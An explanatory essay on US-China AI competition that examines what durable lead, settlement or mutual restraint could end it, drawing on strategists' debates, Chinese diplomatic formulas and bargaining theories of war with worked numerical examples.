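# What would count as a stable end state in US-China AI competition

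## The competition and what it would mean for it to end

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival in the field. Companies do most of the competing. Their governments back them with money and rules, and Washington also restricts what Chinese companies may buy. Both governments expect leadership in AI to bring economic and military strength, but they disagree about what leadership means. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), Washington is betting on having the most capable models, while Beijing is betting on spreading cheap, "good enough" ones through its own economy and the developing world. Neither government has said what would end the competition.

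### Where the two countries stand

The United States and China compete in four areas of AI: frontier models (the most capable at a given time), the chips and computing power that train and run them, adoption in the economy, and military use.

The United States leads in frontier models by about six months. The New York Times reporters Volz and Metz (2026) gave that as the usual estimate among Western experts in September, in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many tests of AI models into a single index. In its data, which run to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 is American, and Chinese models trail by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Any estimate in months depends on the tests used.

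The American advantage is much wider in compute, the computing power that AI models need, which comes mostly from specialised chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese factories cannot close that gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

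Adoption is harder to compare. American firms lead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. But Chinese firms sell cheaply and give many models away, so revenue probably understates how much people use them. China may well be ahead in robots and factories. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey were impressed by Chinese AI in the physical world.

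No public measure shows whether the US or China is ahead in military use of AI. American forces have used Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, and China has spent a decade on "military-civil fusion", a programme for moving civilian technology quickly into its armed forces. The closest thing to a measurement is a test of hacking. For *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack simulated computer networks. A Chinese model released in October 2026 did about as well on three new networks as an American model from June. This suggests that China is about four months behind in hacking, which is only a small part of what makes an army effective.

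The main American measures in this contest are export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools, computing access or technology abroad. Washington applied them to chipmaking tools for China from 2019 and to AI chips from 2022, then tightened them in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). The two countries have also held talks. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November but did not resolve their disputes over chips and controls, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

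### The vocabulary of endings

In the study of war and strategy, an *end state* is the condition a strategy aims to reach, after which a government can cut back the effort that got it there. The Allies' end state in the Second World War was a disarmed and occupied Germany, and once they achieved it, the United States sent most of its soldiers home.

A *steady state* is more modest. The competition continues indefinitely, within limits both sides can live with. Xi seems to have something like this in mind when he speaks of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But the limits might not hold. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who warned, a day after the Shenzhen meeting, that new American curbs on AI chips would test the thaw.

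A *settlement* is a bargain, written or tacit, in which each side accepts limits or concessions in exchange for the other's. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended in a settlement. The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade the island and quietly removed its own missiles from Turkey.

*Mutual restraint* means that both sides refrain from some AI development or use, out of fear of the response or under an agreement. One example would be both armies keeping humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. Trump and Xi agreed that this should happen, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Restraint and settlement overlap when an agreement keeps the restraint in place. But rivals can hold back out of fear alone, and a settlement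 can consist of trades that slow neither side's AI, such as chips for minerals.

A *theory of victory* is an account of how one side's actions will cause the opponent to accept the outcome that side wants. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia on the theory that mounting damage would lead its president, Slobodan Milošević, to pull his forces out of Kosovo, and after 78 days he did. Strategists most easily leave out the opponent's acceptance. A plan to build better models than China, for instance, explains how to get ahead, but it is a theory of victory only if it also explains why Beijing would accept coming second.

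*War termination* is the study of when and why warring sides stop fighting, and whether the peace lasts. In the Korean War, one of the field's standard puzzles, negotiators talked for two years while the front hardly moved, then signed an armistice that has held for more than seventy years. The United States and China are not at war over AI, so the field's findings apply to them by analogy, which fits better in some respects than in others.

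### Three tests of stability

An arrangement between rivals counts as stable here if it passes three tests:

1. Neither side gains by breaking it.
2. It survives shocks.
3. Each side can see whether the other is keeping to it.

These criteria are a working test, not a law of politics. A simple case shows why all three matter and how they depend on one another.

Suppose two neighbouring countries agree not to fortify their common border, and a fort costs 3 units of money to build. While only one side has a fort, it can bully the other into concessions worth 2 units a year, such as grazing rights or tolls. Once both sides have forts, the advantage disappears and each has spent 3. A country that breaks the agreement and keeps its advantage for *T* years therefore has a net gain of 2*T* − 3, which is positive only if *T* is longer than a year and a half.

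*T* is the time the neighbour takes to notice the new fort plus the time it takes to build one in reply. If patrols pass every month and a fort takes six months to build, the cheat gets at most seven months of advantage. That is worth about 1.2 units, and the fort costs 3, so a sensible government does not build it. Now suppose the patrols never visit one mountain pass, and a fort there stays hidden for two years. The advantage then lasts two and a half years and is worth 5 units, a net gain of 2. The terms of the agreement are the same in both cases. The first test fails in the second case only because the third one has failed, which is why negotiators care so much about *verification*, the means of checking that the other side is doing what it promised.

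Shocks can change the result of the same calculation. Suppose a new building method cuts the price of a fort to 1 unit, though the work still takes six months. Seven months of advantage is now worth slightly more than the fort costs. The agreement is no longer safe, even though the patrols are just as good and neither government has become more hostile. A shock can also be non-technical, such as a new ruler who values the grazing rights twice as highly.

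The United States and Britain made a bargain of roughly this sort in 1817. The Rush–Bagot agreement limited each side to a few small warships on the Great Lakes, where a large warship is hard to hide. The United States gave notice during its Civil War that it would withdraw, then changed its mind, and the agreement remains in force.

An arrangement can pass the tests without being fair. A border deal could leave one country permanently poorer than the other and still last for centuries if the poorer country had nothing to gain by breaking it.

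### Why "winning the race" names no end state

American politicians mostly describe the contest with China as a race. "We are leading China by a lot," Trump said, in a clip that opened a Brookings podcast in June 2026. His claim is about who is ahead now and leaves open what happens next. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, none of the governments and companies racing for supremacy in AI has "a clear vision of what 'winning' looks like".

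One difficulty is that first place can be lost. Business Today (2026) quotes a finding from Stanford University's annual AI Index that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead. Epoch AI's index, by contrast, shows American models in front throughout. An end state is a condition in which the competitors can ease off, and on either measure a leader that did so with a margin of a few months would soon lose it.

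Being first to develop a technology can also do little to end a competition. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and most of the nuclear arms race came after that.

A result ends a contest only if the loser stops trying or no longer matters. The Soviet Union stopped trying to land people on the Moon within a few years of the American landing in 1969, and put its effort into space stations instead. Carthage no longer mattered as a rival to Rome after the Romans destroyed the city in 146 BC.

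Neither condition holds for China in AI. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs are short of compute, partly because of American controls and partly because they have less capital. But they have not stopped competing. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, a large sum even though Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China also still matters a great deal, including to the Pentagon, because its models arrive within months of the best American ones.

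There is also no single opponent to beat. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the United States has three frontier champions, while China has a changing group of dozens. Few people had heard of the Chinese company DeepSeek before early 2025, when the attention it drew wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. If an American strategy bankrupted DeepSeek, most of its Chinese peers would remain.

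Some Chinese developers may not be pursuing the same goal as American labs. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages in the industry and Beijing's own priorities have pushed them towards other kinds of progress. A company that wants to put cheap models in every factory has little reason to quit because an American lab has released a more capable one. If a Chinese model took the lead, it is also hard to imagine the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, deciding that the competition was over.

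### Three candidate outcomes

Three outcomes could in principle end the competition, which merely taking first place could not do. A *durable lead* would put one country so far ahead, for so long, that the other stopped competing at the frontier or could no longer threaten the lead. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells frontier models, urged American policymakers in May 2026 to "lock in" such a lead. In a *negotiated settlement*, each government would accept limits or make concessions because the other did the same, for example looser chip controls in return for Chinese limits on the most dangerous models. Under *mutual restraint*, both countries would hold back from certain kinds of AI, either because they had agreed to or because each feared what the other would do if it went ahead.

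## What each government and its strategists say success would be

Neither government has said which of these outcomes it wants. American strategists have publicly debated for years what success against China would be and whether Washington should name it at all. In Beijing, officials have offered a formula for the relationship, and scholars debate how long the rivalry will last. Most of this writing treats AI as one part of a wider contest.

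### Whether strategy needs a stated end

In *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019), Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan argued against naming an end state. Both had served under Barack Obama, and under Joe Biden they became deputy secretary of state and national security adviser, respectively. They complained that Washington had agreed to compete with China without deciding what it was competing for, and proposed a steady state in which the two countries would live alongside each other, without illusions, on terms that suited American interests and values.

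For four decades the United States had traded and talked with China partly to change its political system, and that had failed. They thought that trying to force China into surrender or collapse would repeat the mistake by harsher means. The Communist Party had proved adaptable, and China's economy had passed 60% of American output in 2014, which the Soviet economy never did. They also rejected a "grand bargain" in which Washington would concede a sphere of influence in Asia, because the American concessions would be permanent while China would probably break its promises once it grew stronger. That left a limited competition in which the United States would stop trying to restore military primacy in the western Pacific and concentrate on deterring attacks, and China would accept that American forces were staying in the region.

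Michael Mazarr, a political scientist, accepts much of this in *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry* (Engelsberg Ideas). He agrees that Washington cannot force change on Beijing and has to compete hard for now. But he thinks that failing to define an end state is itself harmful, because officials then cannot tell which parts of the rivalry matter most and end up contesting everything. His example is the American controls on chips. Washington first described them as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few militarily useful technologies. China found ways around the controls, Washington expanded them, and Beijing came to see them as an attempt to cripple its chip and AI industries in general.

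Mazarr also warns that Chinese leaders will probably see an endless contest as a permanent campaign to weaken their country, which helps hardliners and could tempt either government to act recklessly. To make American pressure look temporary, he proposes that Washington describe a future in which the two countries still compete but preparing for war with each other is no longer a main task. China would remain a great power and would follow a few rules, such as not coercing its neighbours or stealing technology.

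Mazarr acknowledges that a more relaxed China would have to emerge from Beijing's own thinking. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, replies that American officials cannot build a strategy around an event they cannot cause. His reply appears in Blanchette and McElwee's *Defining Success* (2024), a collection of essays from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He would list the interests that the United States means to secure and tell Beijing which changes in its behaviour would ease the rivalry, such as ending military threats against its neighbours.

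Mazarr has a point about the chips, but it is not obvious that an endgame would have kept export controls narrow. An official cannot work out from a goal of friendlier relations in 2050 how many advanced chips China may buy this year. Doshi's steady state has the same gap, because he wants terms of coexistence "maximally favorable to the United States", and more favourable terms are always conceivable. To decide on an export licence, an official needs to know how much of an advantage is enough, and neither man offers a way to measure that.

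Domestic politics favours naming an end state. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute points out, also in the CSIS collection, that Biden's advisers wrote about steady states while Biden promised to "win the competition for the 21st century against China". Cooper doubts that voters will make large sacrifices for a competition with no end. He suggests a first phase of firmness for as long as Xi holds power, perhaps another 10 to 20 years, and a second phase of either a fresh start with new leaders or political change from within. Doshi objects that Beijing would notice the second phase and read every action in the first as a step towards it. Donald Trump's second administration has not settled the argument. Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping (2026) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences observe that it has never formally and systematically defined its China strategy.

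### Competitive coexistence

If Washington did want to name an ending, it would need a theory of victory. The historian Hal Brands sees two basic possibilities short of war, and he sets them out in Blanchette and McElwee's collection. The first, *competitive coexistence*, relies on changing the minds of Chinese leaders. It has four steps, and each depends on something that might turn out to be false:

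1. The United States and its allies keep a favourable military balance in the western Pacific, hold on to their economic and technological advantages, and resist Chinese coercion for many years. The coalition has to survive changes of government in a dozen capitals.
2. Chinese leaders conclude that their present course is defeating itself. They have to blame their own policy for their setbacks, because if they blame American hostility they have a reason to arm faster.
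3. Xi, or more probably a successor, pulls back on Taiwan and on the American alliances in Asia. A leader who wants to do this also has to carry the party and the army.
4. Washington recognises the change and eases off in turn, by treaty or by tacit bargaining. American officials have to be able to tell a change of heart from a pause.

Brands doubts the last two steps in particular. Soviet leaders in the 1950s often spoke of "peaceful coexistence" when they wanted a breathing space, and Beijing could do the same. The wait could also be very long. If Xi rules until 82, the age at which Mao died, a new leadership would not take over until 2036. If he rules until 92, the age at which Deng Xiaoping died, the wait would be a decade longer.

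His main objection rests on a suspicion that the Communist Party regards any world order led by a democratic superpower as a threat to its survival. If so, no amount of patient resistance would persuade the party to accept one. He cites Deng, who accused Washington of waging a "smokeless World War III" against the party when relations were unusually good, and the former diplomat Fu Ying, who wrote in 2020 that the United States had never given up its wish to overthrow the party's rule.

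These quotations could support a more hopeful reading, since they come from people who fear being overthrown, and that fear might ease if Washington convincingly gave up the idea of overthrowing them. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, two former State Department officials, argue along these lines in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, warning that an openly hostile posture would only entrench Beijing's harsher policies. But the United States has already tried reassurance, and Doshi found in his study of party documents that the fear persisted through the years when American policy was welcoming. So reassurance may be necessary for coexistence, but it probably isn't enough.

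### Regime failure and the argument for victory

In Brands's second theory, *regime failure*, the United States would again block China's gains abroad, but the change would come from China's own problems, which are slowing growth, an ageing population and a political system that responds badly to complaints. Over time these would leave China too weak to challenge the United States seriously, or would produce a different kind of government. Brands does not assume that this would be a democracy, and a milder dictatorship might be enough.

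The model is the American policy towards the Soviet Union that the diplomat George Kennan proposed in the 1940s. Kennan expected Soviet power to mellow or break up if the West prevented its expansion, and American governments mostly waited for this without trying to overthrow the Kremlin. The same approach would work on China only if its internal troubles outweigh its considerable strengths, the party doesn't gamble on a war while it still can, and whoever comes next is less hostile. Doshi thinks nobody can promise the last of these, since Russia eventually ended up under Vladimir Putin after communism fell. Brands admits that nobody knows whether outside pressure would speed up the party's decay or help it hang on by stirring up nationalism.

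The main objection is that, in the meantime, Chinese leaders have much less reason to accept limits on the competition, including limits on AI, if they believe Washington is waiting for their downfall. America's allies are also uneasy, and a strategy of holding the line depends on them.

Even so, Brands judges that "the balance of evidence supports the more pessimistic theory". He writes that American officials should hope for coexistence but prepare for a rivalry that ends only when China's power or government changes. He calls this judgement tentative because both theories rest on guesses about a distant future.

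Some Republicans would go further and make victory the declared aim. *No Substitute for Victory*, by Mike Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, argues that the United States should win the competition instead of managing it. Gallagher chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, and Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. To them, winning means that Beijing stops trying to defeat the United States and its allies, whether by war or by cold-war means, and that people in China, including elites, look for ways to run the country that do not depend on repression.

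Pottinger and Gallagher explain how this would come about in *What Does America Want from China?*, a reply to their critics. They claim that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they become more comfortable, an idea they borrow from Richard Pipes. Pipes, a historian who helped shape Ronald Reagan's Soviet policy, expected Moscow to moderate only when it began to doubt its own ability to govern. In Pottinger and Gallagher's account, détente in the 1970s invited Soviet aggression, which abated after Washington turned confrontational. They conclude that the United States should do nothing that adds to the Chinese Communist Party's strength or confidence. They deny that this amounts to regime change and quote Pipes on "letting Communism subvert itself".

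Mazarr finds their aim vague and their method dangerous. In 1940 and 1941, American pressure left Japan to choose between giving up its ambitions and fighting a war it could not win, and it chose war. He also thinks the Soviet case gives them little support. Drawing on the historian Vladislav Zubok, he argues that Reagan's belligerence strengthened the hardliners in Moscow, and that reform came from decades of falling confidence in the Soviet economy.

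The two accounts agree that the Soviet Union softened because its leaders lost faith in their own system. They disagree about whether American pressure helped, and a single case cannot settle that. Pottinger and Gallagher reply that China's economy is in a crisis reminiscent of the Soviet one, and that the Chinese and Soviet economies are of roughly similar size relative to America's. But size seems irrelevant if what mattered was the leaders' confidence. Yamaguchi (2026), an analyst at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, thinks in *The US-China Summit and the "Constructive Relationship of Strategic Stability"* that Beijing may now be prone to overconfidence.

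### Beijing's formula

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump agreed to Xi's formula of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) explains what Beijing means by the phrase. "Positive" stability means that cooperation is the main business of the relationship. "Healthy" stability means that competition stays within proper limits and one side's gain is not the other's loss. "Constant" stability means that policy does not swing like a roller coaster, and "lasting" stability means no war.

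Few Americans would object to any of that. The difficulty is Wang's condition that both sides respect each other's political systems, right to development, and "core interests and major concerns". Yamaguchi notes that China's core interests include unification with Taiwan and its territorial claims, so an American government that accepted the full formula would in effect accept those claims. He regards the formula as a reworking of the "new type of great-power relations" that China promoted in the 2010s. The Obama administration first hesitated over that phrase and then declined it, because of the same clause about core interests.

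The wording has since changed. In May the White House added that the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, when Xi visited Washington, the two leaders had agreed on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). In China Daily's *New progress in constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability evident* (2026), Wang defined respect as respecting the other side's core interests, fairness as cooperation that benefits both, and reciprocity as dealing with each side's concerns on an equal basis. Beijing had adopted the two American words, put its own word, "respect", first and defined all three. Americans, including Campbell and Sullivan, usually use "reciprocity" more narrowly to mean equal access to each other's markets.

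In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit. Liu concludes that Washington wanted economic calm and visible deals, while Xi wanted time, predictability and recognition. The Chinese account treated Taiwan as the most important issue between the two countries, but the White House fact sheet left it out.

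A steady state of this kind seems unlikely to pass the third test of stability, because no one can check whether competition stays within "proper limits." If Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing could say that it had broken the understanding, Washington could deny it, and the text would support both positions. Two weeks after Xi's visit, *Stable, constructive relations* (2026), an editorial in the state-run Beijing Review, acknowledged that "structural inconsistencies" in the relationship remained unresolved.

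### A long stalemate

When Chinese strategists write for one another, they often use a harder term, "strategic stalemate". It comes from Mao Zedong, who argued in 1938 that China, the weaker side, could defeat Japan in a long war of three phases: defense, stalemate and counterattack. *Lost in Translation* (Garcia, 2026) points to these phases as the background to *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), which the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, published on the day Trump landed in Beijing. The CICIR paper describes US-China relations as having entered a new phase of strategic stalemate and urges the two countries to find a way to coexist. Wang and Jiang write of a "comprehensive long-term strategic stalemate" and look five to ten years ahead.

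Xi may also be seeking a lasting balance. *Xi Jinping Has Spent Decades Preparing for a Cold War with the United States* (2025), by the journalist Lingling Wei, draws on conversations with policy advisers in Beijing. Wei reported that Xi wants a balance in which American pressure becomes bearable and China gains time to catch up. The political scientist Minxin Pei told her that a stalemate was the most realistic outcome and the best China could expect for the foreseeable future.

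Pottinger and Gallagher have written that China "isn't aiming for a stalemate". Both claims can be true if the stalemate is only a stage, as it was for Mao. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether Beijing would settle for a balance once it had caught up, and its leaders may not have decided. If they would not settle, the arrangement would last only while China felt weaker, and would fail the first test of stability once China caught up.

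Chinese writers do not all expect China to overtake the United States. In an interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), Jia Min cautions that the slogan "the East is rising and the West is declining" described a particular moment, not a permanent verdict, and that official language has moved on. *China rises in an unstable world* (von Sydow, 2026) surveys Chinese forecasts, most of which describe a prolonged contest in which China takes the lead in developing and adopting new technology.

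In *China's Quest for Global Primacy*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Heath, Grossman and Clark (2021) tried to work out what winning would mean to Beijing. They knew of no official Chinese document on the subject, so they reconstructed the conditions for mid-century from public speeches, policy papers and scholarship. In their account, China would have avoided war with the United States and gained primacy across much of Eurasia, the Middle East and Africa, while American primacy would have shrunk to the Americas. The United States would still be powerful, but it would respect China as the global leader and mostly refrain from harming its interests. The two countries would manage disputes by norms that China upheld and cooperate on terms that China largely set.

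The RAND version is an American reconstruction that the Pentagon commissioned as a planning aid, and it probably makes Chinese policy look more unified than it is. Paul Heer, formerly the senior Asia analyst in American intelligence, believes that Beijing pursues power ruthlessly but knows that global hegemony would be ruinously expensive and probably out of reach. Still, the RAND version resembles the American steady state. In both, the rival survives, the two countries avoid war and can cooperate, and the rival ranks second and follows rules it did not write.

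### What success would mean in AI

The United States has stated its goal for AI more explicitly than its goal for the rivalry as a whole. *Winning the Race*, the AI action plan the White House published in July 2025, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It proposes to achieve this by removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, exporting American AI to allies, and enforcing chip controls more strictly. The plan does not explain why China would accept the result, so one of Brands's theories would have to supply that explanation.

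Under competitive coexistence, dominance in AI would work by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States is superior and will remain so. A lead of about six months in models is probably too short to persuade them. The American advantage in compute is more impressive, but Beijing is spending heavily to reduce it. If persuasion has to wait for Xi's successors, the United States would need to hold its lead into the mid-2030s at least.

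If the hoped-for end state is regime failure, the purpose of US dominance in AI would be to deny China the technology. Chip controls would slow China's growth and add to the party's troubles, but AI could just as well relieve those troubles. It might make up for some of the workers China loses as it ages, and Campbell and Sullivan were already arguing in 2019 that AI combined with mass surveillance made organised opposition harder. Anyone counting on the party's decline therefore has a strong reason to want tight controls, and a lot to lose if chips get through.

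Campbell and Sullivan's own steady state called for narrower curbs, covering technologies critical to national security and human rights and set in consultation with allies, with ordinary trade in everything else. They warned that overreach could push other countries towards China. Security-critical AI is hard to separate from ordinary AI, because the same general-purpose model can write advertisements and break into computer networks.

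China's official AI goals cover both global rank and domestic use. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a position only one country can hold. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 instead aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those adoption targets while the United States kept its lead in AI models.

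In principle, both governments could succeed if Beijing cared more about adoption than about rank. The main obstacle is compute. Running AI across an economy of China's size takes an enormous number of chips, and Washington restricts the best ones because they would also serve China's army and its frontier developers. Wang's formula lets Beijing present these restrictions as a denial of its right to development. The two governments have so far kept the issue out of their new trade board, which Liu describes as a forum for "non-sensitive goods" that excludes advanced chips and AI.

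## How wars and rivalries end

Every plan for winning the rivalry with China depends on Beijing eventually accepting an outcome it does not want. Political scientists have studied how governments come to accept such outcomes in war, and their formal work mostly treats war as a kind of bargaining. Two governments want different things, and each can settle or gamble on fighting. A war ends when they find terms that both prefer to more fighting. Asking why they did not find such terms before the war helps show what makes them hard to find.

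### The deals that both sides prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why governments go to war instead of settling. War costs lives and money, so two governments that could foresee the result would both do better to agree to it in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Greed does not explain why they fight, since a greedy government would also rather get its gains without fighting.

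In his example, two players bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, less the $20). Every split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits make up the *bargaining range*.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and one side would win a war with probability *p*. That side would lose *a* in the war, and the other would lose *b*. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if the first side's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The balance of strength determines where this range lies, and the losses from war determine how wide it is. A stronger country can demand a better deal, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight. Nuclear weapons make the range very wide because they make war so destructive.

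### Why governments miss a deal

Each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If both players in Fearon's example were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can believe the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan could not change their minds, because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining its plan would have made winning harder.

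The stakes may also be hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be shared. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because governments can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. Lotteries can also settle such disputes, and Mafia families have used them to allocate building contracts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, takes the lottery idea further. Suppose two countries claim the same holy city, and one of them would have a 60% chance of winning it in a war. Both would do better to draw lots at those odds, since their chances of getting the city would be unchanged and nobody would die. But the loser of the draw would still have its army and could refuse to give up the city. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is that nobody can enforce the result.

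In a *commitment problem*, a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns wanted to avoid a war, but they refused because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded.

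The same problem arises when one country is growing stronger. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, and Germany's ally Austria-Hungary would have to give way. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced that promise later. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

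Fearon's theory does not predict particular wars. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that its conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ends in fighting is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### An illustration: war over a coming power shift

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies Fearon's model. In every period, two countries divide a prize worth 1, such as the income from a trade route. Both know that one of them, the declining side, would win a war today with probability *p*, and that this probability will fall by *D* next period and stay there. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for ever. Fighting costs the declining side a one-off amount *c*. Both countries value income next period at *d* times the same income now, where *d* is less than 1.

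Let *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2. The prize is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. If the declining side fights now, it can expect half of 10, less 0.2, which is 4.8.

If the declining side waits, the most it can get this period is the entire prize, worth 1. From next period on, the rising side will concede only enough to prevent a war, so the declining side will get only what a war would then be worth to it. Suppose *D* is 0.1. A war next period would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 = 3.8, or 3.42 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.42, less than attacking now, so the declining side attacks. If *D* were 0.05, waiting could be worth 4.87 and the peace would hold.

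In general, the declining side fights now if

*dD* > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*(1 − *d*)).

With these numbers, a shift above about 0.058 is enough, which means a fall of six percentage points in its chance of winning.

This war leaves both countries worse off than a permanent even split. If the two sides have equal odds of winning today and lose equally from the fighting, war is worth 4.8 to each, while the split would be worth 5. The rising side would sign a treaty for that split now. But one period later it could cut the declining side's share from 0.5 to 0.38, and the declining side would have to accept, because war would by then be worth no more to it than the smaller share. The declining side can foresee this, so the treaty is worthless to it.

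The example assumes a single, permanent shift in power, after which the rising state concedes only what the other could expect to get from war. A rising state that cared about its reputation might concede more, and a shift that might reverse would be a weaker reason to fight.

The losses from war matter even more. A one-off loss of 0.2 is trivial beside a prize worth 10. If it were 4 or more, the declining side would never attack, however large the shift, because taking the whole prize for a single period would be at least as good as a war. Powell finds it more natural to assume that war destroys part of the prize for good. If it destroys a fifth, very patient countries fight only over a shift larger than 0.25.

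History gives the mechanism some support. Between established rivals, a perceived shift in relative power doubles the chance of war, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Great Strategic Rivalries*. Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* covers 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. The sample is small, and historians can disagree about which cases belong in it. Neither of its two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe after reunification, led to war between the rivals.

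AI could bring a shift of this kind. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The risk depends on how far and how fast AI would change each side's odds of winning a war, and on how much the attacker would lose by attacking. An attacker would lose much less by sabotaging an AI project than by going to war.

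### How fighting ends a war

If a war began because two governments disagreed about their relative strength, fighting brings their estimates together, because battle results are harder to fake than claims. Eventually both can see a deal they prefer to more fighting. In the Russo-Japanese War, Russia had lost most of its fleet and several large land battles by the summer of 1905, while Japan was running short of men and money. They made peace that September on terms that reflected both countries' positions. Japan took control of Korea and southern Manchuria but did not get the payment it had demanded.

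*Every War Must End* (1971), by the American strategist Fred Iklé, argues that leaders often plan battles more carefully than they plan how to end wars. One of its cases is Germany's submarine campaign of 1917. The German navy calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American troops could affect the outcome. The submarines came close to that figure and at times passed it. But the British organised convoys and kept fighting, and the campaign helped bring the United States into the war. The planners were roughly right about the sinkings, but they lacked a sound theory of victory, an account of how the sinkings would make Britain give in.

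Uncertainty about an opponent's strength and tactics explains short wars better than long ones. Powell reports that the 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted 15 months on average, but 13 lasted three years or more. Civil wars last much longer, and 70 of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999 went on for at least five years. By then the two sides usually know each other's strength and tactics well, so that uncertainty can hardly be what keeps them fighting.

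Better information sometimes leads to war. In 1938 British officials could still believe that Hitler wanted only the German-speaking lands on his borders. After he occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, they became increasingly sure that no concession they were willing to make would satisfy him, and Britain went to war that September.

Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) examines Britain's decision to fight on after France collapsed in the spring of 1940. Britain's chances had fallen sharply, and a government that set its aims only by its chances of winning should have lowered them. Some ministers did want to explore terms. Winston Churchill refused, largely because he expected Hitler to break any peace once Britain had weakened its position by accepting one. Reiter argues that this kind of fear can make a country fight on for total victory even when it is losing, since a defeated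 and occupied enemy cannot break its word. Britain and its allies later demanded Germany's unconditional surrender and got it.

A war can end without total victory even when one side can't trust the other's promises. By the middle of 1951, both sides in Korea had a fair idea of each other's strength, but the armistice talks then stalled for a long time over whether prisoners had to go home against their will. After the armistice, the United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea and kept troops there. South Korea did not have to trust the North's promises, because a new invasion would have meant another war with the United States.

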